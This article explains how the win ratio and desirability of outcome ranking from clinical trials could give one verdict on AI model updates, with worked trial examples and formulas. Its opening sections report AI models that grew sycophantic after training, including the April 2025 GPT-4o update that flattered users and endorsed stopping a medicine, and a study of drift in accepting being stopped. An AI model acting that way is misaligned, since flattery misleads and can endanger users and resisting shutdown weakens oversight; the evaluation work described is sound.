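# The win ratio and desirability of outcome ranking as single verdicts on AI model updates

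## Why a model update might need a single verdict

The win ratio and desirability of outcome ranking (DOOR) are statistical methods for clinical trials. Both start with a list of possible patient outcomes, in order of importance, and use it to compare patients who received a new treatment with those who did not. Each method produces one number that reflects both benefits and harms.

Developers of AI models face a similar decision. A model update replaces a deployed AI model with a new version, often under the same name. The new version may make fewer false statements but refuse more harmless requests, or flatter its users less but get more facts wrong. Each such measurable aspect of a model's answers is a behaviour dimension, and a change for the worse on one of them is a regression. The developer has to decide whether the new version is good enough overall to release. Nobody appears to have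 published work applying the win ratio or DOOR to that decision, so the case for trying it rests on experience from trials, separate evidence about how models change, and worked examples.

### Why behaviour moves on many dimensions at once

A language model produces all its answers from one set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so training it for one purpose also changes the parameters it uses for everything else. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They trained five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on conversations they had rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. On questions about facts, medicine and disinformation, the warm versions were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often on average than the originals. When the user's message also contained a false belief, the gap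 grew to 11 points. The warm models had become more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth.

Standard tests showed almost no sign of this. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that one small model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, and the models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Training two of the models towards a colder style did no comparable damage, which suggests that the cause was warmth rather than retraining in general.

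An average over dimensions can be just as uninformative. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first ran a set of questions covering seven dimensions of alignment. Scores shifted clearly on two of them, whether a model seeks resources beyond what its task needs and whether it accepts being stopped or modified, but the overall score did not move. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two dimensions and added a standard set of harmful requests, and the change again appeared in particular dimensions. The experiment deliberately trained two small open models on harmful advice, so it shows that a single score can miss a shift, but not how often ordinary updates cause one.

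Evidence on deployed models is thinner, though it points the same way. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a repeat of a long-conversation test, run about two months after the original results. Through OpenAI's API, GPT-4o behaved much as before, while the balance of good and bad behaviour in ChatGPT-5 had reversed. GPT-4o's steady results make a difference in test conditions a less likely explanation, but still a possible one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) includes a small manual check of several versions of Anthropic's Claude. Code for database queries and user logins stayed stable, but tasks that asked for structured data often broke. One version wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python.

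An update can also make a model worse on some questions within a dimension that improved on average. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies "negative flips", questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. On one set of short programming problems, the old version solved 121 to 296 problems, depending on the pair of versions, and the new version failed 17 to 40 of those.

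### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known regression to pass a developer's review came in OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI published two accounts of it, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on April 29, 2025, and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2.

An update of this kind combines many small adjustments to training into a single model, after engineers have tested them one at a time. In much of the training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that rated well. The signals measure whether answers are correct, safe and helpful and whether users like them, and the relative weights of the signals shape the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial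 alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the company's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, including those for behaviour. People also seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small number of users and compare their reactions with other users'. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the launch process measured it.

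OpenAI went with the good numbers despite the unease of a few testers. It began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Over the weekend users posted examples of lavish and inappropriate praise. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had endorsed a decision to stop taking a medicine (Infobae, *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (Engadget, *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, 2025). Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about a day.

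In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the second, it said it would treat issues such as hallucination, deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them well or A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add evaluations for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and publish known limitations with each update.

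Two things went wrong here. First, a measurement was missing, and no way of combining results can make up for that. Second, the available evidence conflicted, and OpenAI had no settled order of importance for resolving the conflict. At the end of the process, when it already knew the results, OpenAI in effect ranked user approval above everything outside the blocking safety tests. OpenAI's account is the only one from inside the company, and it gives no figures for how much sycophancy rose.

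For a later update, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared the August 15 and October 3, 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model on new sets of test questions, including one on emotional reliance. Adding measurements does not settle which should come first, and users disagree about that. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, paying customers, many of whom liked its warm style, objected so strongly that the company restored it within 24 hours. OpenAI set the final retirement for February 13, 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users still chose the model, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026).

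On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Its answers to a set of health questions became about 12% shorter. Infobae, citing OpenAI's safety document, reported that the new version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of the company's measures. It still made fewer factual errors than the August model. Its score on the health questions, adjusted for length, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and its score on a harder subset fell from 27.2 to 22.8. Its score on a mental-health test fell from 51.7 to 48.7. The release note included no comparative results for flattery, so there is no published figure for the intended gain to weigh against these losses.

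### How a clinical trial reaches its verdict

Medicine has dealt with such mixed results for decades. In a randomized trial, investigators assign patients by chance to two or more groups, called arms. One arm receives the new treatment and another receives a placebo or the existing treatment. Because the assignment is random, a sizeable difference between the arms afterwards is good evidence that the treatment had an effect. The investigators specify in advance which outcomes they will count, such as death, stroke or a hospital stay. For a model update, the old and new versions correspond to the arms, and behaviour dimensions correspond to the outcomes.

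Serious outcomes are often rare, and a trial large enough to detect a change in each one separately can be too expensive to run. Investigators therefore combine several into a composite outcome, and usually analyze the time until a patient first has any one of them. They usually summarize the result as a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which events occur in the two arms over time. A hazard ratio of 0.87 means the rate is 13% lower under the new treatment.

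The CLEAR Outcomes trial had exactly that hazard ratio. It compared bempedoic acid, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with placebo in 13,970 people who could not or would not take statins, over a median of 40.6 months. The composite consisted of death from cardiovascular causes, non-fatal stroke, non-fatal heart attack, and coronary revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The American College of Cardiology's *Cholesterol Lowering via Bempedoic Acid, an ACL-Inhibiting Regimen* (2023) puts the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, at 0.79 to 0.96. On this measure the drug worked. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, took the composite apart:

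| Patients with the event | Bempedoic acid (6,992 patients) | Placebo (6,978 patients) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any event in the composite | 819 | 927 | −108 |
| Cardiovascular death | 269 | 257 | +12 |
| Stroke | 135 | 158 | −23 |
| Heart attack | 261 | 334 | −73 |
| Coronary revascularization | 435 | 529 | −94 |

One patient can appear in several of the lower rows. Added together, those rows give a net difference of 178 in the drug's favour, and heart attacks and revascularizations supply 167 of it. The largest gain came in the least important component, and the most important one showed no gain at all. (The review prints a hazard ratio of 0.79 for CLEAR, apparently by mistake, since that figure belongs to the other trial beside it.)

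Twelve extra deaths among 526 could easily be due to chance, so the trial gives no good reason to think that bempedoic acid raises cardiovascular mortality, and 73 fewer patients with heart attacks is a real benefit. But the headline "fewer major cardiovascular events" suggests fewer deaths, which CLEAR did not find. The composite also left out some harms. Gout affected 3.1% of patients on the drug against 2.1% on placebo, and gallstones affected 2.2% against 1.2%.

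Counting only the first event also distorts the result. Non-fatal events tend to come earlier, so they dominate the analysis, and a patient who is hospitalized and later dies counts only for the hospital stay. EMPEROR-Preserved, a trial of the drug empagliflozin in heart failure, used a composite of cardiovascular death and hospitalization for heart failure. Pocock and colleagues counted 148 cardiovascular deaths, 32% of the total, that the main analysis left out because a hospitalization had come first.

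An unweighted average of model evaluations has much the same defect. If false medical statements and overlong answers count equally, a large drop in overlong answers can outweigh a rise in false medical statements and improve the average.

### Separate tests or one ranked comparison

One remedy is to drop the composite and examine each outcome separately, and the natural tool for this is the non-inferiority test. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is no worse than the old one by more than a stated amount, rather than whether it is better, as an ordinary trial does. Investigators fix this amount, called the non-inferiority margin, before they see the data. They accept the new treatment as non-inferior if the whole confidence interval for the difference stays on the tolerable side of the margin. For a model update, the margin is the largest regression that a developer will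 tolerate on a given dimension.

Passing this test is different from finding no significant difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the old version makes a false statement in 10% of answers and the new one in 10.5%, and that the margin is 2 percentage points. With 1,000 independent answers from each version, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about −2.2 to +3.2 points. The increase is not statistically significant, but an evaluation this small could miss a regression of 3 points. Because the interval extends past the margin, the new version fails the test. With 10,000 answers each, the interval narrows to roughly −0.3 to +1.3 points, and the same version passes.

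Separate tests show how an update affects each dimension, but they don't settle whether to accept it. Some dimensions will improve while others get worse, and a long list of tests creates a difficulty even when nothing has changed. If an update leaves 20 dimensions exactly as they were, and each test independently has a 90% chance of confirming this, all 20 will pass only about 12% of the time. A developer who requires every test to pass would therefore reject most harmless updates, while one who allows a few failures still has to choose, after seeing the results, which dimensions matter.

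The alternative is to keep the composite and rank its parts. Pocock and colleagues say the win ratio arose from this need. It compares patients in pairs on the most important outcome first, and moves to the next only when that outcome does not show which patient did better. In CLEAR, deaths would come before revascularizations. For a model update, a developer might put dangerous advice first, then false statements, sycophancy, needless refusals and length, and would have to commit to that order before seeing how the new version performed. The question is whether such a ranked composite can give one fair verdict on an update without hiding a regression.

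## How the win ratio is computed

To compute a win ratio, investigators pair every patient who received the new treatment with every patient in the control arm. A trial with 300 patients in each arm has 90,000 such pairs. Each pair goes through the same steps:

1. Compare the two patients on tier 1, the most important outcome. If one did better, stop there. The pair is a win if the better patient had the new treatment and a loss if the better patient was a control.
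2. If tier 1 shows no difference, compare them on tier 2, and carry on down the hierarchy until a tier separates them.
3. If no tier separates them, record a tie.

The win ratio is the number of wins divided by the number of losses. *The win ratio approach for composite endpoints* (Redfors, Gregson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a trial that ranks death first, then stroke, then the number of hospital stays for heart failure. Of two patients being compared, the one who lives longer wins, even if that patient had five hospital stays and the other had none. If both survive, or both die on the same day, the investigators look at who had a stroke first. If that also ties, they compare the number of hospital stays.

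An invented trial with six patients shows the calculation. A, B and C took the new treatment, and X, Y and Z took a placebo. The investigators followed all six for 24 months and ranked death as worse than hospitalization. In the table, each comparison scores +1 if the new treatment wins, −1 if it loses and 0 if there is a tie.

| | X (hospital in month 10) | Y (died in month 8) | Z (no event) | Average score |
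|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no event) | win on tier 2 | win on tier 1 | tie | +2/3 |
| B (hospital in month 14) | win on tier 2 | win on tier 1 | loss on tier 2 | +1/3 |
| C (died in month 20) | loss on tier 1 | win on tier 1 | loss on tier 1 | −1/3 |
| Average score | +1/3 | +1 | −2/3 | +2/9 |

There are five wins, three losses and one tie, so the win ratio is 5/3, or about 1.67.

The same calculation applies to real trials. COAPT tested MitraClip, a device for repairing a leaking heart valve, in 302 patients with heart failure and compared them with 312 who did not get the device, which makes 94,224 pairs. Redfors and colleagues compared the pairs first on death and then on first hospitalization for heart failure, and report 42,330 wins and 26,277 losses for the device, a win ratio of 1.61. The other 25,617 pairs tied.

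### From a significance test to an effect size

*Combining mortality and longitudinal measures in clinical trials* (Finkelstein and Schoenfeld, 1999) used pairwise comparisons before the win ratio was introduced, to combine deaths and repeated measurements of patients' condition in a single test. As described in *Generalizing the Finkelstein-Schoenfeld Test to Incorporate Multiple Alternating Thresholds* (2024), the method compares each patient with every other patient in the trial and gives the patient 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The test statistic is the sum of these scores over the new-treatment arm. Comparisons within that arm cancel out, because one patient's win is another's loss. If the treatment makes no difference, the sum should be close to zero. The p-value is calculated from the sum's distance from zero and its variance.

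A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if the treatment did nothing. It doesn't measure how large the effect is.

The win ratio belongs to a wider family of methods described by Buyse (2010) in *Generalized pairwise comparisons of prioritized outcomes in the two-sample problem*. The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, a standard way to compare two groups, counts how often a member of one group scores higher than a member of the other. Buyse extended this counting to several outcomes in order of priority, which could be categories, measurements or times to an event. He also proposed a general measure of the difference between the groups, now usually called the net benefit.

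Pocock, Ariti and colleagues introduced the ratio in *The win ratio* (2012). They preferred to match each new-treatment patient with one control at similar risk, and proposed comparing all possible pairs for trials in which matching was impractical. The preference has since shifted to using all pairs. Redfors and colleagues favour this because they found it hard to define the matching objectively in advance, and often impossible to find a match for everyone.

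### The score as a formula

Call a patient in the new arm $i$ and a control $j$. Let $s_k(i,j)$ be 1 if $i$ did better on tier $k$, −1 if $j$ did better, and 0 if they tied on that tier. With $K$ tiers, the score for the pair is

$$U_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(i,j)\prod_{m<k}\mathbf{1}\{s_m(i,j)=0\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement inside the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The product is therefore 1 only if the pair tied on every tier above $k$. For tier 1, which has no tiers above it, the product is 1. A win or loss on one tier makes the terms for all lower tiers zero, so at most one term of the sum is nonzero. Fang and Li (2026), in *Making Censored Pairs Count*, write the same rule as two formulas, one for wins and one for losses. Investigators may also require a minimum difference on a tier, called the comparison margin, before they count a win or a loss there.

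Now let $p_W$, $p_L$ and $p_T$ be the shares of all pairs that are wins, losses and ties. Three summaries are in common use:

- The win ratio is $p_W / p_L$.
- The net benefit is $p_W - p_L$, which is also the average of all the scores $U_{ij}$.
- The win odds are $(p_W + \tfrac12 p_T)/(p_L + \tfrac12 p_T)$.

For the six invented patients these come to 1.67, 22 percentage points and 5.5/3.5, or about 1.57. They are closely related, as a little algebra shows:

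$$\text{net benefit}=(1-p_T)\,\frac{\text{win ratio}-1}{\text{win ratio}+1} \qquad \text{win odds}=\frac{1+\text{net benefit}}{1-\text{net benefit}}$$

The win ratio and the share of ties together determine the net benefit. If the share of ties is unknown, a win ratio above 1 could mean a very large net benefit or a negligible one. The win odds alone determine the net benefit, because they carry the same information on a different scale.

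### PARTNER and EMPEROR-Preserved

PARTNER was the first cardiology trial to adopt the Finkelstein-Schoenfeld test. It enrolled patients who were not suitable for surgery and had severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Of these, 179 received a replacement valve through a catheter and 179 received standard therapy. The hierarchy was time to death, then time to another hospital stay. Pocock and colleagues give a win ratio of 1.87, with 11.7% ties and a net benefit of 26.8 percentage points.

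Those figures determine the percentages of wins and losses. If 11.7% of pairs tied, 88.3% did not, and a difference of 26.8 percentage points between wins and losses means about 57.6% were wins and 30.8% were losses. Dividing wins by losses gives 1.87 again. In a randomly chosen pair that did not tie, the odds that the patient with the new valve won are 1.87 to 1, a probability of 65%.

The result can also be broken down by tier. On death alone, the published win ratio was 1.70 and the net benefit 18.6 points. These figures imply that deaths decided about 72% of the pairs, 45% in favour of the new valve and 27% against it. The remaining 28% were compared on hospitalization, where the new valve won about 12% of all pairs and lost about 4%. Most of the benefit was therefore in survival, which is also visible in the death counts, with 55 deaths among patients with the new valve and 89 among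 those on standard therapy. A conventional analysis, which counts only each patient's first event, would have left out 61 deaths that came after a hospital stay.

A win ratio of 1.87 does not show by itself how much the treatment cut the death rate, and it does not mean a cut of 87%. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, warn against reading it like a hazard ratio. Their example is ATTR-ACT, a trial of tafamidis, a drug for a disease in which protein deposits damage the heart muscle. The win ratio was 1.70, while conventional analyses pointed to a risk reduction of 20% to 30%. The ratio also does not show when a benefit came or how long it lasted.

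In EMPEROR-Preserved, a trial of empagliflozin in heart failure, most patients in both arms survived without being hospitalized for heart failure. With cardiovascular death as tier 1 and first hospitalization for heart failure as tier 2, Pocock and colleagues calculate a win ratio of 1.25, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.43. They report that 75.6% of pairs tied and the net benefit was 1.9 points.

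A win ratio of 1.25, 75.6% ties and a net benefit of 1.9 points cannot all be right for EMPEROR-Preserved. With 75.6% ties, a win ratio of 1.25 implies about 13.6% wins, 10.8% losses and a net benefit of 2.7 points, while a net benefit of 1.9 points implies a win ratio of about 1.17. Either way, EMPEROR-Preserved looks somewhat less successful than PARTNER by win ratio, but its net benefit is at most about a tenth as large.

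### The standard error when pairs share patients

PARTNER's 358 patients form 32,041 pairs, but these are not independent pieces of evidence, because each patient appears in 179 of them. If a control patient dies in the first week, the new treatment wins nearly all of that patient's pairs. In the invented trial, patient Y accounts for three of the five wins.

Treating PARTNER's untied pairs as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.82 to 1.92 around its win ratio of 1.87. The published interval is 1.35 to 2.54, so the correct standard error is about 13 times as large on the logarithmic scale.

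*Adjusted Win Ratio with Stratification* (2019) includes an extreme case with 100 patients on placebo and one on the active treatment. That makes 100 pairs, but the win ratio estimate depends on how one person fared and lies far from the true value. The estimate improves as more patients receive the active treatment.

The solution is to give each patient one number, the average score over all that patient's pairs, and to measure how much these averages vary within each arm. The averages are in the last row and column of the six-patient table. Write $\bar U_i$ for the average of a new-arm patient, $\bar U_j$ for that of a control, $n_1$ and $n_0$ for the sizes of the two arms, and NB for the net benefit. In a large trial, the standard error of the net benefit is approximately

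$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1^2}\sum_i(\bar U_i-\text{NB})^2+\frac{1}{n_0^2}\sum_j(\bar U_j-\text{NB})^2}$$

In the invented trial this comes to 46 points, for a net benefit of 22 points.

For the win ratio, statisticians work with its logarithm, since a ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. The variance formula in *Empirical comparison of win ratio and joint frailty models* (2025) keeps each patient's share of wins and share of losses separate. It reduces to the expression above with one change. In place of the patient's deviation from the net benefit, use

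$$d=\frac{w}{p_W}-\frac{\ell}{p_L}$$

where $w$ and $\ell$ are the shares of that patient's pairs that the new treatment won and lost. The confidence interval for the logarithm is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and converting its two ends back gives the interval for the win ratio. For the six patients the interval is about 0.2 to 14. The method relies on large samples, so even that width is only a rough guide, but it leaves no doubt that nine pairs from six people are next to no evidence.

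### The dispute over ties

Ajufo and colleagues think perhaps the greatest problem with the win ratio is that it ignores ties, which tend to be common in large cardiovascular trials. They argue that this exaggerates the treatment's effect. One of their examples is TRILUMINATE, which compared a catheter repair of the heart's tricuspid valve with drug treatment. Its pairs produced 11,348 wins, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties. The win ratio was 1.48, but the win odds, which include ties, were 1.28.

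They recommend the win odds in most cases, especially in non-inferiority trials. The win ratio discards ties, but in these trials a tie may mean that the two treatments work equally well, which is the kind of result the investigators hope to establish.

Pocock and colleagues accept that the win ratio, like a hazard ratio or any other relative measure, needs an absolute measure beside it. They recommend reporting the net benefit, both overall and for each tier. They reject the win odds because the figure moves closer to 1 as ties increase and, in their opinion, gives little insight.

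Seven trials show how far the measures can differ. EMPULSE tested empagliflozin in people hospitalized with acute heart failure. PARADISE-MI tested the drug combination sacubitril-valsartan after a heart attack, and PARAGLIDE-HF tested it after a recent worsening of heart failure. Some of the net benefits and win odds below are calculated from the published figures, and the row for EMPEROR-Preserved uses the net benefit consistent with its win ratio and ties.

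| Trial | Ties | Win ratio | Net benefit (points) | Win odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMPULSE | 6.4% | 1.38 | 14.9 | 1.35 |
| PARTNER | 11.7% | 1.87 | 26.8 | 1.73 |
| PARAGLIDE-HF | 26.6% | 1.19 | 6.6 | 1.14 |
| COAPT | 27.2% | 1.61 | 17.0 | 1.41 |
| TRILUMINATE | 38.0% | 1.48 | 12.1 | 1.28 |
| PARADISE-MI | 70.7% | 1.17 | 2.3 | 1.05 |
| EMPEROR-Preserved | 75.6% | 1.25 | 2.7 | 1.06 |

PARAGLIDE-HF and PARADISE-MI have almost the same win ratio. The net benefit in PARAGLIDE-HF is nearly three times as large, but the evidence for it is weaker. The confidence interval for the win ratio in PARAGLIDE-HF ran from 0.93 to 1.52, which includes 1, or no effect. In PARADISE-MI, a much larger trial, it ran from 1.03 to 1.33.

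Ajufo and colleagues are right that a reader who sees only "1.25" will probably overestimate what empagliflozin did for the average patient. But "exaggerates" is too strong a word for the statistic itself. The win ratio correctly estimates the odds among untied pairs, and the mistake is applying it to everyone. Switching to the win odds would not change the verdict on significance. *An IPCW Adjusted Win Statistics Approach in Clinical Trials* (2025) explains that the tests for the win ratio, win odds and net benefit all compare the same chances of winning and losing, so they agree in large samples. A report that follows Pocock's advice already supplies the win odds, since they are the net benefit on another scale.

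The objection matters more when people want a single number, as a developer deciding on a model update might. Suppose that 98% of comparisons between two versions tie, and the new version wins 1.2% and loses 0.8%. The win ratio is 1.5, which looks impressive even though nothing has changed for most users. The net benefit is 0.4 percentage points and the win odds are 1.008.

Ties can also make harm look small in the net benefit. If the new version wins 0.1% of comparisons and loses 0.3%, the net benefit is −0.2 percentage points, which would fall within a non-inferiority margin of one point. But the win ratio is 0.33, because the new version was worse in three out of four comparisons where the two differed. If those losses are dangerous medical answers, the ratio is the more useful warning. A developer who published only one of the two figures could make either update look better than it is.

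Investigators can also reduce the number of ties by adding a finer measure at the bottom of the hierarchy. EMPULSE had 265 patients in each arm and four tiers. Pocock et al. (2023), in *The win ratio method in heart failure trials*, report how many pairs remained tied after each one:

| Tier | Wins | Losses | Still tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to death | 7.2% | 4.0% | 88.8% |
| Number of heart-failure events | 10.9% | 7.7% | 70.2% |
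| Time to first heart-failure event | 0.2% | 0.5% | 69.5% |
| Change in symptom score at 90 days | 35.9% | 27.1% | 6.4% |

The symptom questionnaire decided nine in ten of the pairs that reached it, which left few ties. But it also supplied 8.8 of the 14.9 points of net benefit, so the verdict depended mostly on the least important tier.

### Unequal follow-up

In trials, some ties arise only because investigators observed the patients for different lengths of time. Patients join at different times and some drop out, so investigators can compare a pair only over the period when they observed both patients. If one patient leaves after six months and the other dies in month ten, the death does not count in that comparison, even though it is in the data.

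The win ratio depends partly on the length of follow-up. *The efficacy of finerenone on hierarchical composite endpoint analysed using win statistics* recalculated the results for finerenone, a heart-failure drug, for every ten days of follow-up. The win ratio was already 1.43 at 60 days and stayed above 1 from then on, while the win odds increased gradually. Redfors and colleagues point out that longer follow-up also gives death more influence, because more patients die.

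Fang and Li argue that the conventional win ratio need not correspond to a well-defined quantity in the population, since different pairs are compared over different lengths of time. The usual remedy is to choose a time horizon in advance, compare every pair on what happens up to that point, and give fully observed pairs extra weight to make up for pairs lost to dropout. A pair is then compared on hospitalization only if both patients are known to have survived to the horizon.

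That requirement discards a lot of information. In HF-ACTION, a trial of exercise training in 2,331 people with heart failure, pairs known to have tied on death became scarcer and pairs with an unknown result became more common as the horizon lengthened. Fang and Li's own method estimates the probability that a pair with an unknown result would have tied, and counts it as that fraction of a pair.

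Tests of language models mostly avoid this difficulty. An answer to a fixed question is complete when a grader reads it, so whether two answers tie depends on the answers and the grader, not on when observation stopped. Long conversations are an exception, because some users leave before anything has had time to go wrong.

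## How desirability of outcome ranking and partial credit work

The win ratio compares patients one outcome at a time, whereas in DOOR, investigators assign each patient to one of several categories, ranked from most to least desirable, based on the combined benefits and harms that patient experienced. They compare the arms only after categorizing every patient.

Evans, Rubin and colleagues (2015), in *Desirability of Outcome Ranking (DOOR)*, proposed the method for trials of antibiotic use. Their general-purpose scale has five categories:

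1. Clinical benefit without adverse effects
2. Clinical benefit with some adverse effects
3. Survival without clinical benefit or adverse effects
4. Survival without clinical benefit but with adverse effects
5. Death

Every patient belongs in exactly one category, and the investigators define the categories in the trial protocol. Because "clinical benefit" involves judgement, Evans and colleagues also suggest that the people who judge outcomes should not know which treatment a patient received.

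Hamasaki, He and colleagues (2025), in *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research*, explain why benefits and harms should be combined for each patient before groups are compared. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients benefit from a treatment and 50 suffer an equally important harm. If these are the same 50 people, nobody is better off overall. If they are different people, 50 patients benefit without harm, and the treatment is a good one if doctors can identify those patients in advance. Separate analyses of benefit and harm give 50% and 50% in both cases. A model evaluation has the same problem if it reports separate shares of useful answers and answers with a false statement, because the useful answers may be the false ones.

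### The DOOR probability

The usual summary is the DOOR probability, the chance that a random patient from the new arm has a more desirable outcome than a random control, with ties counting half. If the $n_1 \times n_0$ pairs contain $W$ wins and $T$ ties, it is

$$\text{DOOR probability}=\frac{W+\tfrac12 T}{n_1 n_0}$$

A value of 50% favours neither arm. The numerator is the Mann-Whitney statistic, which dates from 1947, and statisticians can calculate it without listing any pairs. They pool the two arms, give rank 1 to the worst outcome, and give tied patients the average of their ranks. If $R$ is the sum of the ranks in the new arm, then

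$$W+\tfrac12 T=R-\frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2}$$

The subtracted term removes comparisons between patients within the new arm.

The DOOR probability contains the same information as the net benefit and the win odds:

$$\text{DOOR probability}=\frac{1+\text{net benefit}}{2} \qquad \text{win odds}=\frac{\text{DOOR probability}}{1-\text{DOOR probability}}$$

PARTNER, the heart-valve trial with a net benefit of 26.8 points, would have a DOOR probability of 63.4%. DOOR therefore differs from the win ratio mainly in how investigators decide who won a pair.

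The confidence interval needs the same care as the win ratio's, and the one in the 2015 paper was wrong. The paper's worked example has 26 invented patients, 13 in each arm. The new arm won 109.5 of the 169 pairs, counting ties as half, which gives 64.8%, and the paper reported a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 71%. Loewenthal, Davis and Dymock (2023), in *Correct Calculation of Confidence Interval for Proportion of Superior Comparisons*, pointed out that the calculation treats the 169 pairs as independent. Their corrected interval is 43% to 87%, which includes 50%, so the example gives no good evidence that the new strategy is better. Other trial reports had copied the error, two of them in the first four months of 2022. Evans agreed that the interval was wrong but recommended a different correction, which performs better when many pairs tie.

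### When categories and tiers disagree

DOOR and a tiered comparison give the same answer when the DOOR categories follow the tiers exactly. For example, comparing patients first on death and then on hospitalization, each recorded as yes or no, sorts them into four groups, from best to worst: alive without a hospital stay, alive with one, dead without one, and dead with one. If those groups are the DOOR categories, in that order, both methods give the same result for every pair of patients, so every summary calculated from the wins, losses and ties also matches.

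The win ratio and DOOR differ when investigators want a ranking that a strict order of tiers cannot express. De Backer, Verbeeck and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Landscape of Hierarchical Multi-Component Strategies*, analysed one simulated trial of 200 critical-care patients both ways. The tiered analysis compared patients first on death, then on being at home on day 28, and then on days without a ventilator, counting only differences of at least three days. A patient who was at home therefore beat one who was still in hospital, however long either had spent on a ventilator. The DOOR analysis used seven categories, and ranked a patient who was still in hospital but had more than 25 ventilator-free days above one who was at home but had fewer than 10.

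Categories have their own drawback, because their cut-offs can separate similar outcomes and group very different ones. In the seven-category scale, patients with 10 and 24 ventilator-free days could share a category, while patients with 9 and 10 could not. The tiered comparison treated 9 and 10 days as a tie and 10 and 24 as a clear difference.

The tiered analysis left 13% of pairs tied and gave a net benefit of 19 points, with a p-value of 0.015. DOOR left 37% tied and gave a DOOR probability of 58%, equivalent to a net benefit of about 16 points, with a p-value of 0.052. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the tiered result is statistically significant. The example shows that the verdict can depend on the choice of method when the evidence is borderline. It doesn't show that tiers are generally more sensitive, because De Backer and colleagues did not design it as a fair comparison of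 the methods.

DOOR also describes each arm separately, which a tiered comparison cannot do. In the simulated trial, a chart of the DOOR categories shows that 8% of patients died in each arm. The tiered analysis shows only that the new arm won 7% of pairs on death and lost 7%.

### Choosing the categories

A scale of this kind needs good reasons for its order. The Antibacterial Resistance Leadership Group (ARLG), a research network with funding from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, surveyed infectious-disease clinicians to build one for bloodstream infections with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. According to ARLG's *Desirability of Outcome Ranking (DOOR)*, the clinicians cared about adverse events, infectious complications and the disappearance of symptoms, as well as cure, when they compared outcomes.

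Hamasaki and colleagues describe how ARLG learned from a survey that clinicians considered failure to respond to treatment, an infectious complication and a serious adverse event about equally important if the patient survived, and considered having more of them worse than having fewer. The resulting scales put death at the bottom and rank the survivors by their number of events.

Counting events keeps a scale short. Hamasaki and colleagues find that three to six categories usually work well, whereas a proposed scale for epilepsy trials, cited by De Backer and colleagues, has 60 scenarios to rank. A developer who marks each model answer as pass or fail on dangerous advice, false statements, sycophancy, needless refusal and length would have 32 possible combinations to rank. Putting all answers with dangerous advice in the bottom category and ranking the rest by their number of other failures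 reduces these to six categories.

The price is that events in the count become interchangeable. DORI-05 compared two antibiotics, doripenem and levofloxacin, for complicated urinary tract infections, with 374 patients in each arm. Hamasaki and colleagues list both the whole outcomes and their parts:

| | Doripenem | Levofloxacin |
|---|---|---|
| Alive, no events | 263 | 253 |
| Alive, one event | 93 | 111 |
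| Alive, two events | 16 | 9 |
| Alive, three events | 1 | 1 |
| Died | 1 | 0 |
| *Part:* no clinical success | 81 | 113 |
| *Part:* infectious complication | 23 | 5 |
| *Part:* non-fatal serious adverse event | 25 | 14 |

The category counts give a DOOR probability of about 51%, close enough to 50% that chance could easily explain the difference. This figure combines 32 fewer treatment failures, 18 more infectious complications and 11 more serious adverse events with doripenem. A doctor who thinks complications are worse than a failed first treatment would want a different scale. Hamasaki and colleagues report that regulators asked whether efficacy or safety events could take priority, and that versions with either priority were easy to construct.

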